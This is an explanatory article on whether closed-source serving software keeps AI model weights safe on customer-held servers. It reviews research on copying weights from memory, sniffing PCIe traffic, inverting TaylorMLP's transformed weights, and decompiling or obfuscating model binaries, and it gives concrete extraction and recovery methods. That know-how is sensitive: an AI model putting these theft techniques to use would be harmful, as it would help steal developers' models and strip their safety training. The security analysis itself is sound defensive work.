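# Does closed-source software protect model weights on customer-held hardware?

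## Model weights on a customer's machine

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, has billions of them, sometimes a trillion or more. They are arranged in big tables. To answer a question, the model turns the text into numbers and multiplies those by one table after another. Most of the computing time, data, and years of trial and error that a developer puts into a model go into producing the weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture (the shapes of the tables and the order of the arithmetic) can run the model on any hardware big enough, without paying the developer or being monitored by it. They can also train the model further, for instance until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

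Developers have mostly protected model weights by keeping them on their own servers or a cloud company's. Customers send text to the model over the internet and receive text back. Some customers can't use this arrangement because law or their own policy forbids them to send certain data off-site, and AI developers are beginning to offer them proprietary models inside data centres that the customers own or control. This puts both the weights and the software that runs the model on customer-held hardware, though the developer can still keep the software's source code secret. Whether that secrecy protects the weights depends on who is trying to take them and what other protections the machine has.

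It helps to have a size in mind. Take a model with one trillion parameters (a parameter is a single weight) at one byte each. That is 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB), which fits on a portable drive. A network link of 10 gigabits per second, nothing special in a data centre, moves 10¹⁰ bits each second, and 1 TB is 8 × 10¹² bits:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800\ \text{seconds} \approx 13\ \text{minutes}$$

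Real transfers run somewhat below the rated speed, and a model with two bytes per weight takes twice as long. A thief worried about network monitoring can copy the weights slowly. At about 3 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream, the copy takes a month. A developer that runs its own data centre can cap outgoing traffic and raise an alarm when a server sends too much, but on a customer's premises the customer may well run the network.

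### From disk to GPU memory

A serving stack is all the software that turns a user's request into the model's answer. It includes a server program, the libraries it calls, the code that runs on the GPUs (the processors that do the model's arithmetic), and the drivers the operating system uses to control the GPUs.

The weights are stored on disk as a set of large files. When the service starts, the server program usually reads these files into the machine's main memory, and the driver copies the weights from there into the GPUs' memory. Some setups load them directly from disk to GPU. A server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs has roughly 1.4 TB of GPU memory in total, so the trillion-parameter model fits on one such server if the software splits it into eight parts, with some room left for each conversation's working data.

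When a request arrives, the server program checks it, turns its text into tokens (integers that stand for words or pieces of words), groups it with other users' requests and passes the batch to the GPUs. Small GPU programs called kernels multiply the tokens' numerical representations by the weights and produce a probability for every possible next token. The stack picks one, appends it and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. In normal operation, only text leaves the machine.

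The weights therefore exist in at least two places, and encryption doesn't protect both equally. A vendor can encrypt the files on the disk, but the kernels need the plain numbers, so the stack has to decrypt them at some point. Methods exist for computing on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a model of this size. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* also distinguishes theft of stored files and keys from theft at runtime, when a compromised process holds the decrypted material. Disk encryption thus protects the weights on a stolen drive but does much less to protect those on a running server.

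### What the vendor ships

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language, with meaningful names and comments that explain what each part is for. A compiler turns this text into a binary, a file of instructions that a processor runs directly. Code in this compiled form is called native code. In a serving stack, it comes mainly from C, C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++ for programming GPUs.

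Closed-source software is software that the vendor ships only as a binary. A customer who installs a closed-source serving stack typically gets the compiled server and libraries, the GPU code, some configuration files and the model's weights, which may be encrypted. The customer does not get the source code, comments, internal tests or history of changes and fixes, and the vendor has usually stripped most of the names from the binary. The binary still contains every instruction the processor needs to run the program. A person can turn it back into readable instructions (disassembly) and then into approximate source code (decompilation).

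Contracts usually forbid customers from reverse engineering the software or extracting the weights. The customer agreement of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, bars customers from trying to disassemble or decompile its software, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker. AWS's general terms for AI services also bar customers from trying to extract model weights. Such clauses give a vendor grounds to sue, but they don't slow down copying and probably won't deter someone who has already decided to steal the weights.

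Native code written in C, C++ or CUDA does not check memory accesses by default. Suppose a server sets aside 1,000 bytes for one field of a request, and a user sends 5,000. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra bytes overwrite whatever is next in memory. Sometimes that includes the address of the next instruction the processor will run, which lets the user choose that address. A flaw that lets input write or read outside the memory meant for it is called memory corruption. At worst, it leads to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs instructions of their choice on a machine just by sending it data.

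Hardware can also protect the weights, whether the software is open or closed source. A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs code in memory that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine and from its administrator.

### Who owns, houses and runs the machines

NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, published a design in 2026 for running proprietary models in environments that customers control. These can be cloud accounts or the customers' own premises. NVIDIA describes current practice as a compromise: a model behind an online interface protects the developer's property, a model with openly available weights on the customer's machines protects the customer's data, and neither does both. Its design is supposed to do both, by delivering the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to a TEE that has passed a check. NVIDIA promises the model provider exclusive control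 of "model weights and source code", so it counts the code as a second thing to protect and gives the job of protecting both to the hardware. (NVIDIA sells the hardware in question, so the promise is also a sales pitch.)

In December 2025 AWS launched AI Factories, a service that installs AWS infrastructure in a customer's data centre. On 2 December 2026 Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) that Claude models would run there. Customers reach them through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, while the computation happens on site. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported the same for OpenAI's models, which Amazon's announcement does not cover.

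The installed base is not yet large. Amazon named three organisations, the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian companies Forlex and Petrobras, as "looking to" bring Claude on premises. AWS estimates that a new installation takes three to six months after the data centre is ready. KBY Technologies, in *Claude On Premises*, noted that AWS had given no price or list of countries, and had not said whether the offer was generally available or in preview.

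"Customer-held" also covers several arrangements, and AI Factories is a rather mixed one:

- The customer houses the machines. AWS writes in its FAQ that the building may be the customer's own or space that the customer leases from a co-location provider, so the landlord can be yet another party.
- AWS supplies the machines, including the GPUs or AWS's own Trainium chips, the network and the storage. The FAQ does not name their legal owner. (One trade-press account has the customer providing the hardware, which contradicts AWS.)
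- AWS administers the machines. The FAQ is explicit that only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure. The customer's administrator decides which AWS accounts may use it, which is a much smaller power.
- Anthropic or OpenAI owns the model.

Business Quarter reported that management also runs through a regular AWS region outside the building, but prompts and answers stay inside unless the customer chooses otherwise.

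A customer of AI Factories has the weights on its premises but, by design, has no administrator's login to the machines that hold them. AWS says that Nitro, the hardware and firmware beneath its servers, also gives AWS staff no way to log in to a host or read its working memory. Amazon says that the newest version, Nitro v7, extends what it calls "Zero Operator Access" to the Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs. *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (Infobae, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments. This second-hand account suggests that Anthropic did not want to rely on hidden source code alone.

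Other arrangements give the customer more control. Microsoft describes "edge AI", in which the model runs on infrastructure that the customer owns and operates. The customer can run the vendor's binary, copy it and spend as long as they like taking it apart. This is the hardest case for the vendor, and the argument about closed source is mostly about it.

### Three attackers

How much any protection is worth depends on where the attacker stands.

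A request-only user can only send text to the model and read its answers. This user might be one of the customer's employees or an outsider using a public service built on the model. To reach the weight files, an attacker with this access must first exploit a flaw in the serving stack, such as a memory-corruption bug.

A host administrator has full control of the machine's software but may lack the tools or permission to open the hardware. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read any file, inspect the memory of any running program and replace the programs. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are designed largely to take that power away. Microsoft, which calls this protection confidential computing, warns that without it across the whole path, including accelerators, a privileged host may be able to read decrypted weights.

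A person who can open the machine can remove drives, attach equipment to the wires between chips, or swap components. Passwords and software permissions do little to prevent these attacks, so the attacker does not need an administrator's login. In an AI Factory, the customer's staff normally do not have one, but they are in the same building as the equipment.

One customer may be all three. A bank that runs a vendor's model on its own servers has analysts who send requests, an IT department with administrator accounts, and technicians with keys to the server room. Even if the bank is honest, one bribed technician or one intruder with a stolen administrator password is enough to put the weights at risk. The developer has no say in how carefully the bank hires or guards its passwords.

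### The argument for secrecy

The thought that closed source protects the weights is a natural one. The vendor's software stands between the customer and the weights, and it is harder to attack something that you can't read. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Taking the weights requires understanding or breaking the software.
2. The binary hides how the software works.
3. Without the source code, attackers cannot find usable flaws.
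4. Secrecy costs the defender less than it costs the attacker.

The argument for keeping source code closed seems strongest against an attacker who can only send requests to the server. This attacker needs to find a flaw, usually without a copy of the binary to study, and has to probe the server from outside, where failed attempts may be logged. Publishing the source code would make flaws easier to find. Even an attacker who has the binary needs skilled labour to analyse it, and some won't be willing to put in enough.

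The other premises matter only if the first is true, namely that an attacker must understand the server program to copy the weights. If a host administrator can copy them without that knowledge, it doesn't matter how well the binary hides its workings or how rare its flaws are. The first premise can be true for a user and false for the administrator of the same machine, so a single verdict on "closed source" tends to mislead.

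The claim about the binary can be true even if the claim about flaws is false, because an attacker might find the one missing length check that matters without ever reconstructing the whole program. Both claims are hard to deny if they mean only that secrecy slows attackers down. For the argument to work, though, the delay has to be long compared with the time the weights stay valuable, even for the best-equipped attacker, since one successful copy is enough.

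The last premise concerns whether secrecy hinders attackers more than defenders. A vendor who withholds the source code keeps it from independent researchers who would have reported flaws and from customers who want to check what they are installing. If these people would have found more flaws than secrecy now hides from attackers, secrecy leaves the vendor worse off, even though it makes every attack harder.

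## Copying the weights without reading the code

On an ordinary server, a host administrator can copy the weights without knowing how the serving software works, so the first premise of the argument for secrecy is false for this attacker, at least where no hardware shields the machine's memory. The thief must then turn the copied bytes back into a model that runs. Hidden source code can slow that step, though usually not by much.

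### Plain numbers in memory

The kernels need readable weights, which stay in memory for as long as the service runs, even if that is three months. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the usual pattern for language models, in which the serving stack sends the weights to the GPUs once, at start-up, and the kernels then read the same numbers repeatedly.

Encrypting the files on disk doesn't stop the machine's administrator from copying the weights, because the vendor still has to get the key onto the machine. If the key is on the disk or inside the binary, the administrator already has it, although finding it may take some effort. If the vendor sends the key over the network after checking a licence, the key never has to be written to disk, but the program still holds it in memory for a while, and then the decrypted weights.

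The operating system decides which program may read which memory, and the administrator controls the operating system. Debuggers, which programmers routinely use to inspect running programs, can read the memory of closed-source programs too. The administrator can therefore wait for the program to decrypt the weights and then copy them from memory, without needing the key.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, tried this on phones, where the device's owner is in roughly the position of a host administrator. They collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app shops and found 1,468 that used machine-learning models on the device. In 602 of these (41%), the developers had not encrypted the models. For the rest, the researchers built a tool that runs the app and detects when it returns a large block of memory to the system. By then the app has loaded and decrypted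 the whole model, and most apps don't wipe the block first. The researchers don't need to know how an app decrypts its model, because the tool intercepts a standard memory function that most native programs call.

The researchers tried the tool on 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 of them, and extracted models from 18. (The paper gives this as 66%, but 18 of 29 is 62%.) Many developers had bought the same models from suppliers, so the 18 extractions affected 347 apps. Extra encryption didn't help much. The developers of one lending app had encrypted each model, packed the results into an archive and encrypted that too, but the researchers still found an unencrypted model in memory.

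This evidence is old, and none of the extracted models was larger than 20 megabytes. In a more recent pilot, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, ran the same method on several apps and failed to extract nearly half of the encrypted models. Some of the copies lacked the descriptions of inputs and outputs that a user of the model needs. In other apps, the developers had used decryption functions that the tool didn't recognise, so it captured invalid data.

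Unfamiliar code stopped an automated tool, but it would probably be less effective against a person who spends weeks on one very valuable model. Huang and colleagues filled in many of the missing descriptions by tracing what the app did while it ran. They consider theft from a user's device unsolvable in theory without system-level protection such as a TEE.

### Making the copy run

The simplest method is to copy the binary, the configuration, the weight files and any key or licence they need, then run the whole stack on another machine. The vendor's own software interprets the weights, so the thief can run the model without understanding how any of it works.

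A vendor can tie the licence to one machine or make the program check the licence over the network. Suppliers of models for phone apps do check licences, but Sun and colleagues found licence files unprotected inside app packages. They also found 60 cases of different companies' apps using the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. Some of this sharing may be legitimate, but they suspect that much of it isn't. If a licence check works, a thief has to either remove it from the binary, which means reading at least some of the code, or run the weights on other software.

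To run the stolen weights on other software, the thief needs to know which bytes hold them, what order the tables are in, how the stack stores each number, and what arithmetic the model does with the numbers.

The weights are easy to find on a large server, mainly because there are so many of them. The trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight fills about 70% of the GPU memory in a server with eight B200s. The weights also stay the same between requests, while the conversations' working data changes.

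If a model is stored in a standard file format, a thief has to work out very little. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) examined a Google service that checks images for nudity on Android phones. The researchers looked through the files the service had downloaded to a Pixel 6 and found one with "TFL3" near its beginning, which marks a model saved for TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on small devices. Such a file contains the model's layers, weights and number formats, so anyone who has it can reconstruct the whole model. Google had not encrypted the file, and the researchers didn't have to copy any memory. They converted the model with an existing tool and used the result to alter images so that the filter misjudged them.

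SafetyCore is therefore evidence about formats, but provides little evidence about how well encryption holds up. Guyomard and colleagues also explain why standard formats are so common. An inference engine, the program that loads a model and does its arithmetic, needs careful tuning for each type of chip, and few companies want to repeat that work. Most use one of a handful of engines, most of which are open source, so the code that handles the weights may be public even when the vendor's product is closed. An attacker with administrator rights can look up the engine's loading function and intercept the model as it passes through, even if the developer encrypted the file.

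Number formats are a small obstacle. Developers often round weights to 8-bit integers to save memory, which is called quantisation. In the common version, the file holds an integer $w_q$ for each weight, plus a scale $s$ and a zero point $z$ that many weights share. The original weight is approximately

$$w \approx s \cdot (w_q - z)$$

With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, a stored value of 60 represents 0.02 × (60 − 10) = 1.0. The model can't run correctly without the scale and zero point, so a thief who copies everything it needs gets them too. The thief can't undo the rounding error from quantization, but it is usually small enough that the model still works well.

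A raw copy of GPU memory is harder to use than a file because nothing in it labels the tables of weights. Jain and colleagues rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of Meta's openly available Llama model, or 16 of its layers, from such a copy in about eight hours. They served the model with vLLM, an open-source serving program, and assumed an attacker who knew the architecture and had one example input with its correct output. They then tried different orders of the pieces of memory until the rebuilt model gave that output. This was feasible because serving programs normally put the weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, so there are few pieces to put in order.

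An unpublished architecture is the vendor's best hope here, because a thief with a perfect copy of the weights may not know how to use them. But the thief may be able to infer the architecture, since models are built from a limited stock of layer types, the sizes of the weight tables rule out many arrangements, and an administrator can watch which kernels run and in what order. Jain and colleagues chose not to rely on a secret architecture for their defence, because earlier attackers had often inferred it from such traces. If these clues aren't enough, the thief has to reverse-engineer the binary, and then it does matter how hard the binary is to understand.

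Thieves don't always face this problem. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users soon suspected that it came from the French developer Mistral, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on 31 January in a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), and attributed the leak to an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. Because Llama 2's architecture was public, people could run the leaked model at once with ordinary tools. In one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. The leaked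 version was quantised, but VentureBeat reported that other users already had a good unquantised one.

Mensch described a customer's employee who already had the file and published it. He mentioned no break-in or software flaw, which suggests that no flaw was needed. The case does not test a closed binary with encrypted weights, because Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly" to a few customers. It does show how little a developer can do about a customer's staff. Mistral had watermarked the weights (added a hidden mark that helps an owner recognise a copy), and the employee leaked them anyway. Mensch responded publicly on Hugging Face by suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution".

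### The wires between processor and GPU

An attacker who can open the machine can record the weights on their way to the GPU. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) assumed that the vendor had protected the processor and the GPU well, with an encrypted disk and even a TEE on the processor's side. But the two still exchanged unencrypted data over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's processor and its GPUs. The researchers attached a commercial instrument to record this traffic.

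Closed source did make this attack harder. NVIDIA had not published the source code of its driver and CUDA software or documented the commands that cross the connection. The researchers therefore first used models they already knew to work out what the commands looked like and which kernel belonged to which type of layer. They stored this information in a database, then recorded the traffic of an unknown model while it processed a single image. Only 1% to 2% of the millions of packets were useful.

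The researchers rebuilt three image-recognition models on three types of GPU, taking between 5 and 17 minutes per model. On 10,000 test images, every copy had exactly the same accuracy as its original (98.25%, 93.59% and 91.45%).

Zhu and colleagues had to understand some of NVIDIA's closed software, but they could treat the model owner's program as a black box. Once someone has worked out the commands for one type of GPU and the common kernels, they can reuse that analysis against many models that run on that GPU. A vendor that hides its own server code therefore makes this attack only slightly harder.

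It's unclear how well the attack would work on a large language model. The largest model the researchers stole had 15 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model has roughly 67,000 times as many. Their instrument could store 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction, and even a 500-megabyte image model would have slightly exceeded that. They proposed using an instrument with more storage or capturing the model in parts over several runs. A language model's weights normally cross the connection only at start-up, so the attacker would have to be recording then. Newer GPUs can also encrypt the traffic when they run as part of a TEE.

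### Scrambling the layout

A vendor without such hardware can try to make the copied bytes useless. CloakLM, a system that Jain and colleagues built, does this by scrambling the order in which an attacker finds the weights. Programs use virtual memory addresses, which the machine translates into physical ones using a table, page by page (here, a page is 2 megabytes). The program can therefore see its data in order while the pages are scattered across the chip.

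CloakLM loads the model's layers in a random order and assigns their pages to random physical memory locations. It can also reshuffle the pages while the service runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of virtual address ranges backed by neighbouring physical pages fell from 91% to 2%. CloakLM also fills the PCIe connection with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying through it.

The attacker who rebuilt 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in eight hours then couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A 64-megabyte model takes up 32 pages, and the number of ways to order them is

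$$32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}$$

But this counts only a search through whole orderings. Each page still contains about a million readable two-byte weights, and a cleverer attacker might sort pages by their statistics or solve one layer at a time. Jain and colleagues didn't test such an attacker, and they expect that determined attackers may eventually get around the defence. They tested it against Hermes only in emulation, on a small classifier. The stolen copy's accuracy dropped from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

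The defence adds little overhead, with no measured slowdown in normal answering. One reshuffle takes 1.5 to 3 seconds, and the dummy traffic adds 9 seconds to start-up for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. The defence increases the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes through the PCIe connection from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes, which is still short enough to be only a nuisance for a thief.

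The bigger limitation is that CloakLM is meant to stop only attackers outside the serving software: a neighbour on shared infrastructure, another GPU on the same network, or a person with a probe. Jain and colleagues assume that the operating system, the drivers and everything else on the host can be trusted. The GPU needs the translation table to find the pages, so the table has to be on the machine, and an attacker who can read it can put the pages back in order. Jain and colleagues say that an attacker with this access can defeat any defence that only rearranges memory in software. They describe their aim as making attacks harder, not as secrecy.

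Scrambling could be a useful extra obstacle where the customer's staff can reach the machines but have no login, as in AWS's AI Factories. It gives almost no protection against a customer who administers the server.

### Shipping altered weights

In a more ambitious scheme, the developer transforms the weights into other numbers that produce the same answers and ships only those. The original weights never enter the customer's machine, so an administrator who copies all of its memory still doesn't get them.

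A thief may not need the original weights. Someone who copies the altered weights together with the software that uses them has a working model that runs as fast as the customer's. The schemes that alter weights therefore try to make the altered version worse in some way. TaylorMLP's version is supposed to be up to eight times slower than the original and infeasible to train further. Both restrictions fail if a thief can recover the original weights.

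Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, showed that a thief can. TaylorMLP alters the part of each layer that multiplies by a weight after applying a fixed, publicly known curve $\sigma$, called the activation function. For a single weight $w$, let $a$ be the hidden point on the curve around which the developer approximates it. The developer publishes, in place of $w$, a series of coefficients that include

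$$\Theta_1 = w\,\sigma'(a), \qquad \Theta_2 = \frac{w\,\sigma''(a)}{2}$$

Here $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ are the slope of the curve and the rate at which the slope changes. Neither coefficient gives $w$ away by itself. But if the attacker divides one by the other, $w$ cancels out:

$$\frac{\Theta_1}{2\,\Theta_2} = \frac{\sigma'(a)}{\sigma''(a)}$$

The left side and the curve are both public, so $a$ is the only unknown. The attacker can usually solve for it with standard numerical methods, then divide $\Theta_1$ by $\sigma'(a)$ to get the original weight.

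Yang and colleagues ran the attack on six open models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They recovered 99.76% to 100% of the altered weights to within 1% of their true values. The largest model took less than 10 minutes on a desktop-class machine without a GPU, and they estimated that renting a similar machine for that long would cost $0.22.

They broke only TaylorMLP, so another scheme might survive. More generally, they object that TaylorMLP's designers never defined what an attacker must be unable to do, let alone proved it. They propose several definitions. The weakest requires only that nobody can recover the original weights. A stronger one requires that nobody can get the model's answers with less computation than the altered version is meant to require, since an attacker might find a faster way to run the altered weights without recovering the originals. TaylorMLP fails the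 weakest definition and therefore the stronger one too. A developer can't easily repair a broken scheme after release, because the customer (or a thief) already has the altered weights.

The attack uses the published description of TaylorMLP. A vendor could keep its own transformation secret, but the binary would still have to contain the instructions for computing with the altered weights, because that computation happens on the customer's machine. The protection would therefore depend on how well the binary hides those instructions from someone with plenty of time.

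## Recovering the code from the binary

The second premise in the argument for secrecy is that the binary hides how the software works. That would hinder a thief who has copied the weights but can't work out how to use them, and anyone looking for a flaw in the server program. Many thieves don't need to know how the software works, because an administrator can copy it together with the weights. A binary is hard for a human to read, but it contains every instruction the processor needs.

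### What compiling removes

A compiler drops whatever the processor doesn't need, including comments, most names and most types. A programmer uses types to mark a block of memory as, for instance, a list of user requests. According to *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2022), a decompiler can reliably rebuild a program's structure, such as its loops, but can't recover comments, variable names and custom types. The paper presents a model trained to suggest plausible replacements for the missing names and types.

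This short function in C multiplies a table of weights by a list of numbers, which is most of what a language model does:

```c
/* Apply one layer's weights to one token */
void apply_weights(const float *token, const float *weights,
                   float *result, int rows, long cols)
{
    for (int r = 0; r < rows; r++) {
        float sum = 0;
        for (long c = 0; c < cols; c++)
            sum += weights[r * cols + c] * token[c];
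        result[r] = sum;
    }
}
```

After light optimisation for an ordinary Intel or AMD processor, the core of the function looks roughly like this in a disassembler:

```
outer:  xorps  xmm0, xmm0
        xor    eax, eax
inner:  movss  xmm1, [rsi + rax*4]
        mulss  xmm1, [rdi + rax*4]
        addss  xmm0, xmm1
        inc    rax
        cmp    rax, r8
        jl     inner
        movss  [rdx], xmm0
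        add    rdx, 4
        lea    rsi, [rsi + r8*4]
        dec    ecx
        jnz    outer
```

The comment and the names the programmer chose are gone. A real disassembler would also print addresses in place of "outer" and "inner". Names like `xmm0` and `rsi` refer to registers, which are small storage slots in the processor. The two backward jumps, `jl` and `jnz`, show that there are two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop loads a number, multiplies it by another and adds the product to a running total. The outer loop stores the total and starts a new one from zero.

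An analyst will immediately suspect that this is matrix multiplication. The address in `rdi` never changes, so it probably points to the input, which the program reuses for every row. The address in `rsi` advances by one row each time, so it points to the table of weights. To get the table's size, the analyst can run the program and read the registers when the loop starts. If `ecx` and `r8` both contain 4,096, the table has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. At four bytes each, they take up 67 megabytes, starting at the address in `rsi`. The analyst now knows where the weights are, what order they are in and what the program does with them.

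Real kernels take an analyst longer to understand because they process many numbers per instruction, split the tables into tiles and run on GPUs, which have their own instruction sets. But they still contain the multiplications and additions.

### From machine code to a working model

Researchers have automated this kind of inference for neural networks. Their tools work on binaries from deep-learning compilers such as TVM and Glow, which turn a whole model into a standalone program. The tools try to recover the model's operators (standard steps such as matrix multiplication), how they connect, and the weights.

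Wu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DnD*, presented the first such decompiler that wasn't tied to one type of processor or one compiler. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the program into functions. The compiler normally gives each operator a function of its own, sometimes with a simple follow-up step, so this also separates the operators.
2. It executes each function symbolically, with letters in place of numbers, so that the result is a formula. It then compares the formula with templates for known operators.
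3. It reconstructs the architecture from the order in which the program calls the operators and from which operator uses which output.
4. It works out each operator's dimensions, finds its weights and saves the model in ONNX, a standard file format.

One formula can reveal a lot. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, give the example of a small convolution, an operator that slides a grid of weights across an image. If $i$ stands for the input numbers and $w$ for the weights, both counted from zero, the first output is

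$$o_0 = i_0 w_0 + i_1 w_1 + i_3 w_2 + i_4 w_3$$

The four weights apply to two pairs of inputs, so the grid is 2 by 2. The second pair starts at $i_3$, which means each row of the image has three numbers. The analyst can infer the rest of the operator from this one output because every other output follows the same pattern.

DnD doesn't need to run the program, but newer tools usually do. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) introduced BTD, which records what the program does as it runs and matches the memory addresses that one operator writes with those that the next one reads. Its developers could recompile almost all the recovered models into programs that behaved identically to the originals, and they also moved recovered models to GPUs. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach for small devices such as household gadgets. It observes which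 regions of memory the running program uses and how it accesses them, which avoids much of the slow work of analysing the code itself. NeuroScope is of limited use to others, though. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left it out of their tests in *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* because its release came with too little guidance and it depends on Glow, which its developers no longer maintain.

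Neural networks are unusually good targets for this approach because they do almost the same arithmetic whatever the input. An analyst can usually see all of the code by running a single random input. An ordinary program takes different paths for different inputs, so the analyst would have to try many.

Zhong and colleagues ran DnD and BTD on unprotected binaries of three image models and three models they classed as language models, though one of the latter processes protein sequences. They counted an operator function as recovered only if the tool got both the type of operator and its dimensions right. DnD, which supports only image models, recovered all 82 of the image models' functions. BTD recovered the same 82 in 38 minutes and all 464 of the language models' functions in 1 hour and 42 minutes.

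### Making the binary harder to read

A vendor can respond with obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make it harder to analyse without changing what it does. Companies have obfuscated ordinary software for decades. Zhong and colleagues tried several general-purpose obfuscators on their six models and attacked the results with DnD and an improved version of BTD. They then did the same with NeuroShield, an obfuscator they had designed for neural networks.

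| Obfuscator | DnD, image models | BTD, image models | BTD, language models | Running time, compared with no obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1× |
| Fusor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0× to 1.1× |
| O-LLVM | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.8× to 7.1× |
| Tigress | 0% | 100% | 94.8% | 194× to 633× |
| NeuroShield | 0% | 3.0% | 47.2% | 1.08× to 1.36× |

O-LLVM and Tigress rearrange the program's jumps and loops. Tigress also translates the program into an invented instruction set and adds an interpreter for it. This defeats DnD, which relies on identifying the loops. But BTD records the instructions that the processor executes, then works backwards from an output and keeps only those that contributed to it, which removes most of the added code. Tigress did slow the attack, since BTD needed almost a week for the image models, but it also made the models run at least 194 times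 slower, which is too slow to sell.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed FlatD to improve on O-LLVM. They had noticed that the same operator compiles to nearly the same machine code in different models. For example, softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, looked almost identical in two image models, VGG16 and ResNet50. An attacker can therefore recognise an operator by the structure of its code, mainly its loops. Control-flow flattening is a standard way to hide loops. It cuts a function into blocks and adds a dispatcher that picks the next block by a number, so every block seems to lead to every other. In O-LLVM's version, those numbers are readable in the file. FlatD scrambles them with a secret value that the program computes only when it runs, and it also hides the blocks' addresses.

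With FlatD, BTD identified 38% to 65% of operator types correctly, compared with 91% to 97% with O-LLVM. (For one of the four test programs, the paper gives 64.91% in a table and 61.54% in the text.) Most of the models took 1.3 to 1.9 times as long to run, and the worst took 2.8 times. Zhang and colleagues used the original BTD, which identifies operators from the code of each function. The improved version works from a recording of executed instructions and recovered everything from O-LLVM's flattened binaries. It might also recover everything from FlatD's, because the processor has to follow the real sequence of blocks, and a recording shows that sequence however well it is hidden in the file.

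NeuroShield does better against recordings. It merges several operators into one function, so an attacker can't analyse them one at a time. It also changes the order of the loops, which makes BTD record more instructions before it has one complete output. Finally, it adds fake operators. The compiler runs the model on its training data and notes the range of one value in each operator's output, for example 1.5 to 2.5. It then adds a check so that the program does the real calculation if the value is inside the range and a fake one if it is outside. Real inputs almost always lead to the real calculation, but the random numbers that BTD feeds in often lead to the fake one.

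BTD then recovered only 1 of 33 functions in the image models (3.03%), but 201 of 426 in the language models (47.18%). The totals are smaller than before because NeuroShield merges functions. Language models have more complicated connections between their operators, and the compiler can't easily merge the functions that make those connections. Running time increased by 7.8% to 36.1%, although Zhong and colleagues turned off loop reordering for ALBERT, the slowest model, because it would have made the model about 2.5 times slower.

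The fake operators can also reduce accuracy. If an unusual but real input pushes a value out of its range, the program does the fake calculation and may return a wrong answer. The protein model's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.0%, mainly because it had too little training data to cover the full range. When Zhong and colleagues fed the three language models text or proteins from other collections, 2.5% to 4.8% of the inputs went out of range. They recommend widening the ranges by about half. A commercial language model must handle whatever its users type, so its vendor would need to set the ranges particularly carefully.

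I would put less weight on the 3.03% than its size suggests.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get around the fake operators by feeding the program valid inputs. They think this is difficult because users often prepare their data elsewhere, so a thief who has only the binary doesn't know what valid data look like. But a customer who hosts the whole serving stack already has valid requests, and can record the program while it processes one. Without the fake operators, BTD recovered 12% of the functions in the image models and 62% in the language models. A vendor should probably expect recovery rates closer to these when the attacker is its own customer.

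Hu and colleagues object that NeuroShield leaves the data and the arithmetic exposed while the program runs. Their own system, FLOB, disguises the arithmetic. It uses identities that mix ordinary addition with operations on single binary digits, such as

$$x + y = (x \lor y) + (x \land y)$$

Here $\lor$ (OR) gives a 1 wherever at least one of the two numbers has a 1 in binary, and $\land$ (AND) gives a 1 only where both do. For example, 5 and 3 are 101 and 011 in binary. OR gives 111, which is 7, and AND gives 001, which is 1. Adding these gives 8, the same as 5 + 3. An obfuscator can nest such identities until the expression for a simple sum fills a page.

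These identities work for whole numbers, but neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which a computer stores in separate parts, much like scientific notation. Applying OR to two of them usually gives a meaningless result. FLOB therefore converts each number into a whole number 2,240 binary digits long, does the disguised arithmetic on that and converts the result back. The outputs were identical to the original model's in every test. On NeuroShield's set of models, BTD recovered 4.51% of the functions.

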